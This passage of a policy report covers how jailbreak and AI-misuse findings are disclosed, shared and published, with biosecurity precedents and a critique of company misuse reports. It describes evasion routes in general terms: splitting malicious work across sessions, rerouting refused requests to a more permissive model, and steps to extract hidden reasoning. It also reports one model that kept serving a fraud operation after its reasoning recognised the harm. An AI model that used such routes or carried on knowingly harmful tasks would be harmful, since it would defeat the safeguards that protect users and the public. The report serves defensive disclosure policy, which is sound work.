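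The dispute is also about who decides how serious a jailbreak is. Developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in grading them low because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, companies listen but contest the severity and set their own timetable for repairs. A researcher who has signed an NDA can't easily get a second opinion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their criteria and, ideally, allow appeals to an independent expert. They also want programmes to stay open all year.

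For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would accept reports from vetted researchers, grade them by a common standard and notify all affected companies and relevant governments at once. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund supported by the companies. This would solve the problem of the researcher who can't warn a second company, but Longpre and colleagues caution that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by storing nothing, whereas a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks has to keep the prompts at least long enough to test them. The clearinghouse would need strong security from the start, and it should delete working material once the affected companies have confirmed they have it.

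### What developers tell each other

A developer that finds a bypass in its own records can tell some of its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, about threats such as suspicious actors, and about dangerous capabilities.

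The agreement also limits what a company can do with a competitor's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include improving monitoring, testing models and training them to close a known gap. Each use must serve safety or security, so a company couldn't use what it learned about a rival's weakness in a sales pitch. The Forum also had to set up legal and technical measures to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

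Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that the Forum's members have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. This is presumably level 5 material, which other developers can use to test a classifier but almost no author should publish.

By contrast, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Both accounts may be right, because the survey looked mainly at reporting forms and policies, while exchanges within the Forum are confidential. Neither the February update nor the May brief reports how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. A quarterly count of shared jailbreaks and the median delay would show whether sharing is routine without helping attackers.

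A developer can also write directly to a competitor, which may be the quickest way to reach a company outside the Forum, such as SpaceXAI. Finding someone who will read the message is difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often needed personal contacts to get attention, though a large company's misuse team is more likely than an independent researcher to have them. The sender's lawyers may also want to remove details, because the Forum's protections wouldn't apply. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, which could reduce the need for direct messages.

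### What developers must tell the authorities

Competitors share information with each other voluntarily, whereas incident reports usually go only from a company to an authority, after an event defined by law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't request them. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

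The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and officials must protect the confidentiality of what they receive. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

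These duties leave out most of the findings discussed here. SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU deadlines mostly start when a company learns that its model was involved in serious harm or a major security breach. If a researcher found a universal jailbreak that gives anyone help with a biological weapon, but nobody had used it yet, the developer would generally have no duty under these incident rules to tell the government. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a jailbreak that has caused no harm normally wouldn't qualify.

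The Frontier Model Forum favours keeping reports of such cases voluntary. It argues that very broad definitions would overwhelm authorities with minor reports, and that companies would share less if taking part in an exchange could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, so it has an interest in narrow duties. But its worry that companies would share less is reasonable. The government reportedly shut down access to Fable 5 over a single alleged jailbreak, and a company that expects the same treatment has a strong reason not to disclose one.

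A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. It could cover only universal jailbreaks that get models to help with mass-casualty weapons or severe cyberattacks, and require a level 2 description and the expected date of a fix. Officials could ask for more detail if they could store it securely. Governments may also learn about some bypasses from their own tests. After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners more early access to powerful new models, according to Quartz (2026).

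### When private sharing fails

Every additional recipient could leak the method. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% with six recipients and about 40% with fifty. The full method should therefore go only to people who can repair an affected model, while the signs can go to a larger group.

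An author should also prepare for a leak. She can write the public summary on the day she sends the private report and agree with the developers that she will publish the summary at once if the method gets out. Other companies would then learn the class of technique and the signs of its use at about the same time as the attackers, rather than weeks later.

Sharing the full detail with fewer people reduces the risk of leaks but leaves out more defenders. The Forum has only six members, and SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, is not one of them. If the members fix a bypass on their own models without telling other companies, it may remain open on those companies' products. Firms that host open-weight models are also left out, as are businesses that build on someone else's model and could watch for signs of the bypass. CERT/CC can reach some of them, and the author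 can send others the restricted annex with the method removed.

Sometimes the right person receives the report and does nothing, as apparently happened with Barton-Cooper's email to xAI. Software researchers deal with this by setting a deadline, but a permanent NDA prevents this. Before signing one, a researcher should ask whether she can name the company if it doesn't act, and whether she can send the same finding to CERT/CC and other affected developers. If she can do neither, she may do more good by reporting outside the bounty programme and giving up the chance of a reward. Without an NDA, she can take an unanswered report to CERT/CC and then follow the 30-day timetable suggested earlier.

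Researchers who can't get a response may publish everything. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, people either email flaws to developers and hear nothing back, or announce them on social media to shame the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers choose to post on X, and that users of the technology forum Hacker News reacted to OpenAI's biology bounty mostly by criticizing its NDA. One wrote that the work suited their interests but that signing was a lot to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn that researchers may release vulnerabilities publicly when a company threatens them or breaks its promises, citing an independent researcher who released six in Microsoft products.

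Nobody has counted how many published jailbreaks followed an ignored report, and some people would publish for the attention even if the developer answered them. Anthropic has acknowledged that someone without a legitimate, well-paid channel may also sell a jailbreak on the black market. A developer can reduce both risks with fairly little effort by answering reports, giving a date for its decision, and letting the finder take credit once it has fixed the flaw.

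Authors who share details privately should say so in the public report. One sentence can state which kinds of organisation received the full file and how other defenders can ask for the annex. If Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report had included such a sentence, security teams without an information-sharing agreement would have known where to ask for the indicators.

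## Handling cases where the harm could be catastrophic: lessons from biology

The timetable suggested for ordinary crime doesn't suit details that could help someone start an epidemic, because it works only if an author who publishes too much does limited harm and can be more careful next time. Biologists have argued over such details for longer than AI companies have, and have tried several ways of withholding part of a paper.

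### Why an average can mislead

The estimate for ordinary crime multiplies the number of extra successful crimes by the average harm from each. This works well enough for fraud, because an author who publishes fifty reports will overestimate the risk in some and underestimate it in others. With a weapon that could kill millions, one underestimate could outweigh all the author's good decisions. The probability is also close to guesswork, since nobody knows how likely a particular harmful outcome is, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

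Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a detail would save 100 lives through better defences, and that the worst misuse of it would kill 10 million people. The author thinks there is a 95% chance that publication carries a one-in-a-million risk of this catastrophe, and a 5% chance that the risk is one in 10,000. Expected deaths are 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. She could find out within a year which risk is right, but publishing then would save only 90 lives.

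| Choice | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year and publish only if the risk is the lower one | 85.5 | 9.5 | 76 |

Even when publishing a detail is better on average than never publishing it, waiting is better still, because the author can release the detail later but can't recall it once it is published. According to an article in Science (2013), the internet has made it nearly impossible to recapture sensitive data once they escape.

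But if she learned nothing during the year and then published anyway, she would save 30.5 lives on balance, fewer than if she had published at once. So she should know what she is waiting for, such as a fix or a treatment, and when she will reconsider.

The risk of catastrophe can be a reason to publish a detail as well as to withhold it. If the detail would help health officials catch a pandemic early, keeping it secret could also lead to millions of deaths. This made the best-known dispute over publishing dangerous biology research very hard to settle.

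### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams identified genetic changes that let H5N1, a bird flu virus, spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but about half of the people with confirmed infections have died. Nobody had known whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals, so the result was an important warning, but it could also help someone make such a virus. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to the journal Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to Nature.

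The US government had funded the research, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board advises the government on dual-use research, which people could use for both good and harm. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let readers repeat the experiments. Science's editor said the board wanted him to delete details of the method and the specific mutations from Fouchier's paper, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. It was the board's first such recommendation. Its chair, Paul Keim, justified it by the extreme case rather than the average one. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, he called the worst-case scenarios "just enormous".

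Fouchier's team sent Science a revised version but disagreed with the recommendation, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Nature's editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, said he understood the board's motives but considered the full details of flu research essential for public health. Both journals would consider redacted papers only if flu researchers and the health officials who track the virus worldwide could get the full versions. The US government promised to find a secure way to give those versions to people with a legitimate need, according to statements collected in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012).

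The government still hadn't found a way to limit the papers to approved readers when the NSABB met again in March 2012. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributed the difficulty to complex questions, many of them legal. It didn't list them, but some are easy to guess. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, including those where the virus was circulating, and then stop a large group of people from passing the papers on. The National Academies point out that the US government has policies on spreading research only where it has authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* mentions the option of requiring researchers who see such results to have a federal licence, but a US licence would not have settled who could read the papers in Egypt or Indonesia. The attempt at secrecy also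 started late, since Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September 2011.

At the March meeting the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. According to the National Academies, a meeting convened by the World Health Organization in February had also favoured full publication, once experts had dealt with questions of biosecurity and communication.

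New information had changed the majority's view of the danger and the benefits. One author explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when put directly into their noses or windpipes, not when it spread through the air. The majority concluded that neither paper would let someone make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne in the near term. They had also seen unpublished data suggesting that knowledge of the mutations could help officials monitor wild viruses. They worried, too, that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less.

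The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to someone who wanted to do harm. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along a different path from the laboratory ones, and watching for the published mutations could distract officials from more important changes. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

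Without a secure channel for sharing the mutations, the compromise proposed in 2011 no longer worked, because a redacted paper would have kept them from the people monitoring the virus as well as from attackers. The board did not give the missing channel as a reason to publish, however. It advised identifying dangerous research early, before a paper is ready for publication. An AI tester can follow this advice by agreeing before a test begins who will hold any dangerous results.

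Later that year, NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A H5N1 Research* (2012) described when restrictions might be justified. It named four attributes: the research makes a virus substantially more dangerous, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and someone could misuse the findings with little extra information or skill. These resemble the factors in the estimate for ordinary crime, but that estimate multiplies its factors, so a small value for any one of them lowers the result. The board instead allowed one attribute to be decisive, so that if the potential harm is large enough, it matters less whether misuse would be easy or soon. The board admitted that such assessments depend on informed but subjective judgement, as its own split vote had shown.

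### A toxin sequence and a flaw in DNA screening

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in two papers in the Journal of Infectious Diseases. The standard antitoxins had failed to neutralise it in their tests, so Barash and Arnon withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment was available. This decision was simpler than the one over bird flu because they were withholding only one item, they could say what would justify releasing it, and doctors could learn that the toxin existed without seeing the sequence.

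However, other scientists needed the sequence to check the claim that the toxin was a new type. The toxin turned out to be largely a hybrid of two known types, and in 2015 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Researchers have since published the sequence. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what Barash and Arnon knew in 2013, but made it harder for others to find out that the danger was smaller than it looked.

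A more recent case is a better model for misuse reports because it concerns a weakness in a safeguard. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to design thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin. They asked DNA companies to screen the designs. The software caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), so the two had found what this report calls a bypass.

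The team borrowed its response from software security. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) describes how they consulted the company's security staff and set up a confidential group of screening experts and DNA companies to repair the software. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. This fix was for ricin, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 proteins from viruses) and roughly 70,000 altered versions to see whether it would work more generally. An AI developer should likewise check whether the fix for a jailbreak works more generally.

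Horvitz (2025) reports in *When AI Meets Biology* that the confidential work took 10 months. Around July 2024, the team told a consortium of DNA companies about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The consortium now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. In December 2024, the team posted a preprint that left out many details, and the full paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

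Before the fixes, some of the screening tools caught hardly any of the altered proteins most likely to work like the originals. Afterwards, they caught nearly all of them. These proteins were never made, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory tests of the approach on harmless proteins. It concludes that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped detection.

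The repaired software has also held up fairly well against another way of disguising an order. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) report in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of four screening tools coped without changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

The flaw was therefore probably less dangerous than it seemed in 2023, as with the botulinum toxin. But this time the companies didn't have to wait for the paper to protect themselves, and the team could take its time studying the risk while the repaired software was already screening orders.

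### Giving access by tier

Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate, much longer than the first repair. A biosecurity official at the US National Security Council had advised Horvitz early on not to distribute the first study. The team then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some thought nobody could build defences without the information, and others wanted none of it shared. According to The Tech, Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

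The solution was to publish the main findings and deposit the sensitive material with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, explained in the Microsoft Research podcast that the team asked of each item whether making it public would change the risk at all, given that the design tools were already public. This led them to restore much of the information missing from the preprint. They sorted what remained into three tiers:

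| Tier | Material | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The altered sequences | They would save an attacker the work of generating them |
| 2 | The sequences with a record of which ones the software caught | An attacker could pick out those that had escaped |
| 3 | The computer code for the whole process | An attacker could produce and test new ones |

The distinction between the first two tiers is useful for AI misuse reports. A list of attempted jailbreaks is much less dangerous if the successes aren't marked, because most attempts fail and an attacker would have to find out which ones work. An author who wants to show the range of her tests could briefly describe all the attempts and publish an overall success rate, but keep the individual results private.

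Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The scheme is meant to let most legitimate researchers in. Applicants without a recognised employer can explain why, and IBBIS gives those it rejects its reasons and a chance to reply. Horvitz also provided for material to be released when the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

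This was possible in 2025 and not in 2012 partly because IBBIS already existed and was willing to hold the material, the team could pay for it, and Science accepted the arrangement. The most important difference is probably that far fewer people needed the restricted data. In 2012, officials monitoring bird flu needed to know the specific mutations. In 2025, the DNA companies already had the fix when the Science paper came out, so the data were mainly for researchers who wanted to check the findings or build better software. Authors who get the fix to defenders before publishing can manage the remaining secrecy much more easily.

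The scheme doesn't fit every AI bypass. Someone with a dangerous protein sequence still has to get it made and make it work, whereas a leaked jailbreak prompt is ready to use. While a jailbreak still works, it should therefore go only to the developers who can fix it, and researchers should have to wait. The team was also describing its own experiment, so it had no known offender to catch. A developer reporting misuse often has one, and can't spend 18 months deliberating before warning other developers. Few independent testers can fund an endowment, so they would need an existing organisation to hold their material. Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with others who have hazardous findings involving AI and biology.

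### Information hazards and the costs of secrecy

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this general problem an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the kinds he distinguishes are especially relevant here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a person could develop without the data. An attention hazard comes from publicity that points people to dangerous public information they might have overlooked.

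On the five-level scale, prompts and methods (levels 4 and 5) are data hazards, and a new class of technique (level 2) is an idea hazard. Attention hazards can arise even at level 1. If a report announces that a particular model will help with biological weapons, readers learn which model to use even if the report describes no technique and redacts the prompts. The usual excuse that the fact is already public is only a partial defense, because the report may make the fact more prominent or confirm that it matters.

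The term "information hazard" describes the risk of spreading information but not the harm of suppressing it, so the label alone doesn't settle whether to withhold something. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who argued against suppression during the bird flu dispute. He wanted to include unknown scientists with a fresh view because, he said, the best experiments often come from them. A list of approved readers tends to favour people who are already well known. AI safeguards raise the same problem, since a small group with special access may all overlook the same weakness.

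Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being corrected. Publishing the botulinum sequence would have shown other laboratories that the toxin was a hybrid, and the bird flu board became less worried after it received a fuller explanation of the experiments. In both cases, the error made the danger look greater. Secrecy can equally hide a fix that doesn't work, which would be worse because defenders would rely on it. Even supporters of caution need some evidence to be public. According to Alexanian, biologists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible design found the DNA-screening study more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

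These criticisms are strongest against secrecy with no outside reviewers and no end date. They are weaker against a scheme like the one at IBBIS, where a critic can apply for the data. Racaniello's unknown scientist would still face an obstacle, but the scheme has published rules and would give the scientist a right of reply.

### What Anthropic withheld about biology

Anthropic states in the biology part of its September 2026 report that it withholds the names of institutions and countries, as well as "the specific biological agents or research techniques". It adds that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. The five case studies do not entirely match Anthropic's description of what it withholds.

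| What Anthropic said it withheld | What readers can still learn |
|---|---|
| Institutions | No names, but one project was for a military research institute and another for a state-associated laboratory |
| Countries | No names, but most of the work took place where Anthropic offers no service |
| Biological agents | Chikungunya by name, an H5 bird flu virus, and orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The toxins in the last two cases are mostly unidentified |
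| Techniques | The aims and general approach, but no specific genetic changes or laboratory instructions |

The statement about biological agents is therefore wrong for chikungunya and only partly right for the other viruses. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeated that the company had withheld the agents' names, then named chikungunya in the next paragraph.

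Naming the viruses does little harm, because all three kinds are well known and a would-be attacker would learn far more from the mutations and methods, which Anthropic left out. The names also help readers understand why the company was concerned. But Anthropic also explained why chikungunya might suit an attacker, which creates a small risk of drawing attackers' attention to it. It could have told officials that privately and said publicly only that the virus could be misused. It should also correct its statement to say that it names some viruses but withholds strains, genetic changes and methods. Readers who notice one inaccurate claim about a redaction have less reason to trust the others.

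The redactions probably protect the scientists better than they protect the public from biological weapons. The scientists need that protection because, according to Anthropic's Jacob Klein, the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. But a specialist who knows the virus, the type of institution and the approximate date may still be able to guess who was involved. Before publishing, an author could ask someone in the field to try to identify the laboratory from the draft, and remove details until that person can't.

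In the chikungunya case, Anthropic withheld the name of a competitor's model, an important fact that its statement doesn't mention. Scientists were using a platform that gave them access to Claude through hidden routes. After Claude's safeguards blocked sensitive requests, the platform's developer arranged to send such requests to the competitor's model, which was more permissive. Anthropic told the affected AI companies but didn't name the model publicly. This was a good decision, because anyone with a refused request would have learned where to try next if the name had been published, and the company that needed to act could do so without publicity.

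Anthropic was less careful about revealing the limits of its own safeguards. It explained that its biological classifier is meant mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and that the research on venoms and toxins in the last two cases went ahead largely unhindered. A sophisticated user learns more about evading safeguards from this than from the name of a virus. But such a user could discover this limitation by asking a few questions, and policymakers need to know about it to judge the company's argument that advanced biological capabilities should be available only to vetted users. Publishing the general limitation was defensible, but publishing a list of the subjects that the classifier lets through would not be.

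Omitting the biological details also makes the cases hard for outsiders to assess. In the orthopoxvirus case, the grant application proposed removing a gene to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. A virologist would need to know which gene and which experiments were involved to say how worrying the project was. Anthropic gives some useful context by reporting that a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could also show the full cases to a few independent biologists under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether they agree with its assessment.

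### How the decision differs from an ordinary cyber case

The rules should depend on the potential harm, not on whether the subject is biology or computing. A cyberattack that could kill thousands by shutting down a power grid needs the stricter rules, but a fake vaccine shop doesn't. Many biological cases also fall short of the worst outcome. For instance, the toxins in Anthropic's last two cases can't spread from person to person as a virus can.

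| Decision | Ordinary cyber case | Possible mass-casualty case |
|---|---|---|
| How to judge a detail | Compare the average harm with the average benefit | Also ask whether it makes the worst outcome noticeably easier, and withhold it if the answer is unclear |
| A company hasn't fixed the bypass after 30 days | Name the company | Tell the government and other affected developers; don't publicly link the company to the type of weapon |
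| Signs of the conduct (level 3) | Print them after other developers have searched their records | Print signs from accounts and access routes; share privately which dangerous requests got through |
| The method and prompts (levels 4 and 5) | Publish only after the fix holds on every important model | Withhold them even then, and give vetted researchers access through a third party |
| Who reviews the draft | The affected developers and a few intended readers | The same people, and independent experts on the weapon |

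The rule against naming a company is the hardest to defend, because it removes much of the public pressure to fix the problem. FAR.AI named the models it had jailbroken cheaply. But a tester who names the company behind one unrepaired biological bypass would direct people to a particular weakness, unlike someone publishing a broad ranking. She could name the company for ignoring a serious report without saying what kind of help the model gave. If a government with the power to act also ignores her, the case for naming both becomes much stronger.

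Signs of misuse in account and access data are the exception to the stricter rules. A reseller's hidden route to a model works the same way whether the customer wants to make malware or a biological virus, and describing how to recognise that route reveals no biology. Anthropic could therefore publish how it linked accounts in its biology cases, much as it does for fraud.

Alexanian pointed out that a biological threat can't hurt anyone until somebody produces it, which gives DNA companies and others another chance to intervene. Someone with a working cyber exploit may need only an internet connection. The need for physical production makes a single biological jailbreak less likely to end in disaster than its worst case suggests, but only if the later safeguards work. An author who finds a biological jailbreak, and finds that the model also helps people get around DNA screening, should treat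 the two weaknesses as one finding and warn the screening companies before publishing anything about either.

The stricter rules need a timetable too. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies in the Microsoft project, noted that the AI tools the project tested were two years old by the time the paper came out, and said he would like such a study every six months. Even six months may be too slow for AI models. An author can warn the affected developers on the first day, publish a short summary once the immediate fix is in place, and set a date about three months later for independent experts to review what is still secret. The experts should review it again after each major change in the models or defences, and release whatever no longer adds to the danger.

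## Choosing what to print and what to leave out

After deciding who gets the full file and when, an author still has to write the public version. AI companies, auditors and benchmark makers have written many of these, and they differ widely in what they include.

The table below compares four publications from 2026. It lists Anthropic's September report by chapter because the chapters differ so much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a set of scam and propaganda cases from February. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes a covert test of four chatbots. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well eight open-weight models withstand known jailbreaks.

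| Publication | Actor named | Indicators | Detail on evasion | Success or refusal rate | Fix described | Says what it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Aliases and suspected affiliation | Addresses, domains, chat groups | Access routes at levels 2 and 3; nothing on getting past refusals | None | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic, surveillance | Some vendors and agencies | Account handles, file traces, work patterns | Level 2 | Nine in ten direct requests refused, in one case | In general terms | No |
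| Anthropic, weapons | Country and type of organisation | None | Level 2 | "Many" requests blocked, in one case | New weapons classifiers | No |
| Anthropic, dating-app fraud | Country and type of business | Domains, an address, app names | Level 2, with some of level 3 | The bypass worked in nearly all sampled exchanges | In general terms | Yes |
| Anthropic, copying of its models | Seven companies | None | Level 3, and close to level 4 in one case | "Vast majority" of one lab's test requests failed | Specific changes | Partly |
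| OpenAI, February | Countries, nicknames, some front companies | Some websites and accounts, no list | Level 2 for access, little else | One refusal, no rate | Account bans | Captions mark redacted images |
| GAO | Does not apply | Does not apply | Barely above level 1 in the summary | All four platforms bypassed | Promises by the companies | Titles mark altered exhibits |
| Maple and colleagues | Does not apply | Does not apply | Level 2 | Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% | Does not apply | Yes, item by item |

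### Much about attackers, little about safeguards

Companies print far more about the people they caught than about how their own safeguards failed. In its cyber chapter, Anthropic gives the alias of a Russian-speaking spy and names the malware his group used. It also prints three aliases, a web domain and the name of a customer service bot for one member of an extortion gang, and lists the gang's Telegram groups and server addresses. Security teams can search their own records for these details.

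The cyber chapter prints indicators but doesn't explain how any of these attackers got Claude to write exploits or run intrusions. It reports that some of them reached the model with stolen keys, but not whether Claude refused at first or whether the attackers used a cover story. The November 2025 espionage report described the cover story but printed no indicators. Other AI developers needed the details about evasion, so the cyber chapter is less useful to them in this respect than the espionage report.

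OpenAI's format has no obvious place for describing how users evaded safeguards. It divides most cases under the headings actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. One case concerns a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. OpenAI names the fake dating service and describes how victims were led from a social media advert to a flirtatious chatbot, then to Telegram and increasingly large payments. It doesn't mention whether ChatGPT refused any requests. Many of the requests were for translation and bookkeeping, so the scammers may have had little to evade. If OpenAI had confirmed this in a sentence, other developers would know to look for this kind of fraud in ordinary translation traffic.

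The headings in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, leave out safeguards too. The report covers a Russian group behind a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that planted articles under invented bylines. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. A model has no obvious reason to refuse that, so the VPN may have been most of the evasion. However, Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, says they also used it to create fake leaked documents. An author should explain how they got help with those as well as how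 they reached the service.

One advantage of propaganda cases for an author is that much of the evidence is already public. OpenAI's February report describes a user who generated seven posts with one prompt. The company's investigators found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, apparently because the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827. Readers can check the posts themselves, and the evidence doesn't help anyone get past a safeguard.

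### Refusal rates without the numbers behind them

The most useful refusal rate in Anthropic's report comes from an Iranian case in the surveillance chapter. The actor used free accounts to build spyware and fake sign-in pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards "performed less consistently" when the actor broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

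This is safe to print, since splitting up a task is a well-known technique and Anthropic doesn't show how the actor divided the work. But it gives a figure only for the requests that the safeguards handled well. Other developers would learn more from the refusal rate for the divided work. Anthropic could have published that rate too, at least after improving the safeguard, without revealing any of the requests.

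The number of requests the rate covers also matters. If Claude refused 9 of 10, the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If it refused 900 of 1,000, the range is only about 88% to 92%. Printing the two counts instead of "nine out of ten" is easy and doesn't help an attacker.

In the dating-app case, the operator's instructions made Claude answer as a fictional person in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, which is an unusually frank disclosure. In a few exchanges, including some with users who revealed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude continued. With that detail, other developers can test whether their own models continue with a task after recognising that it is harmful.

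A refusal can also be worth describing when it didn't prevent the harm. OpenAI reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons online, which had very few views. Policymakers can learn from this account that a refusal by one company may only send the work elsewhere, without the account teaching propagandists how to make ChatGPT comply.

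### Fixes described in general terms

In most of its cases, Anthropic writes that it banned the accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. It doesn't say which safeguard changed or whether anyone retested it. Anthropic is a little more specific in the weapons chapter, where it mentions new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but it gives no figures on how well they work.

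Anthropic is better at describing the limits of its bans. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, and Anthropic explains that the platform runs on local models, so it survived the ban. The weapons group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. Readers need facts like these to judge whether a case is over, and the facts reveal nothing about bypassing safeguards.

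### The chapter that goes furthest

Anthropic describes evasion in most detail in its chapter on distillation, training one model on another's answers. It accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this covertly on a huge scale. They particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before answering, which Anthropic tries to prevent others from accessing.

Anthropic describes the main steps two of the companies took to recover this reasoning, in order but without the exact wording, which brings the account close to level 4. It also gives examples of what some labs asked Claude to do, which it says are a small sample of the techniques. At the time, Anthropic was still introducing defences against these tactics. One recent defence, which stops users from altering the text before Claude's reasoning, applied only to new API accounts.

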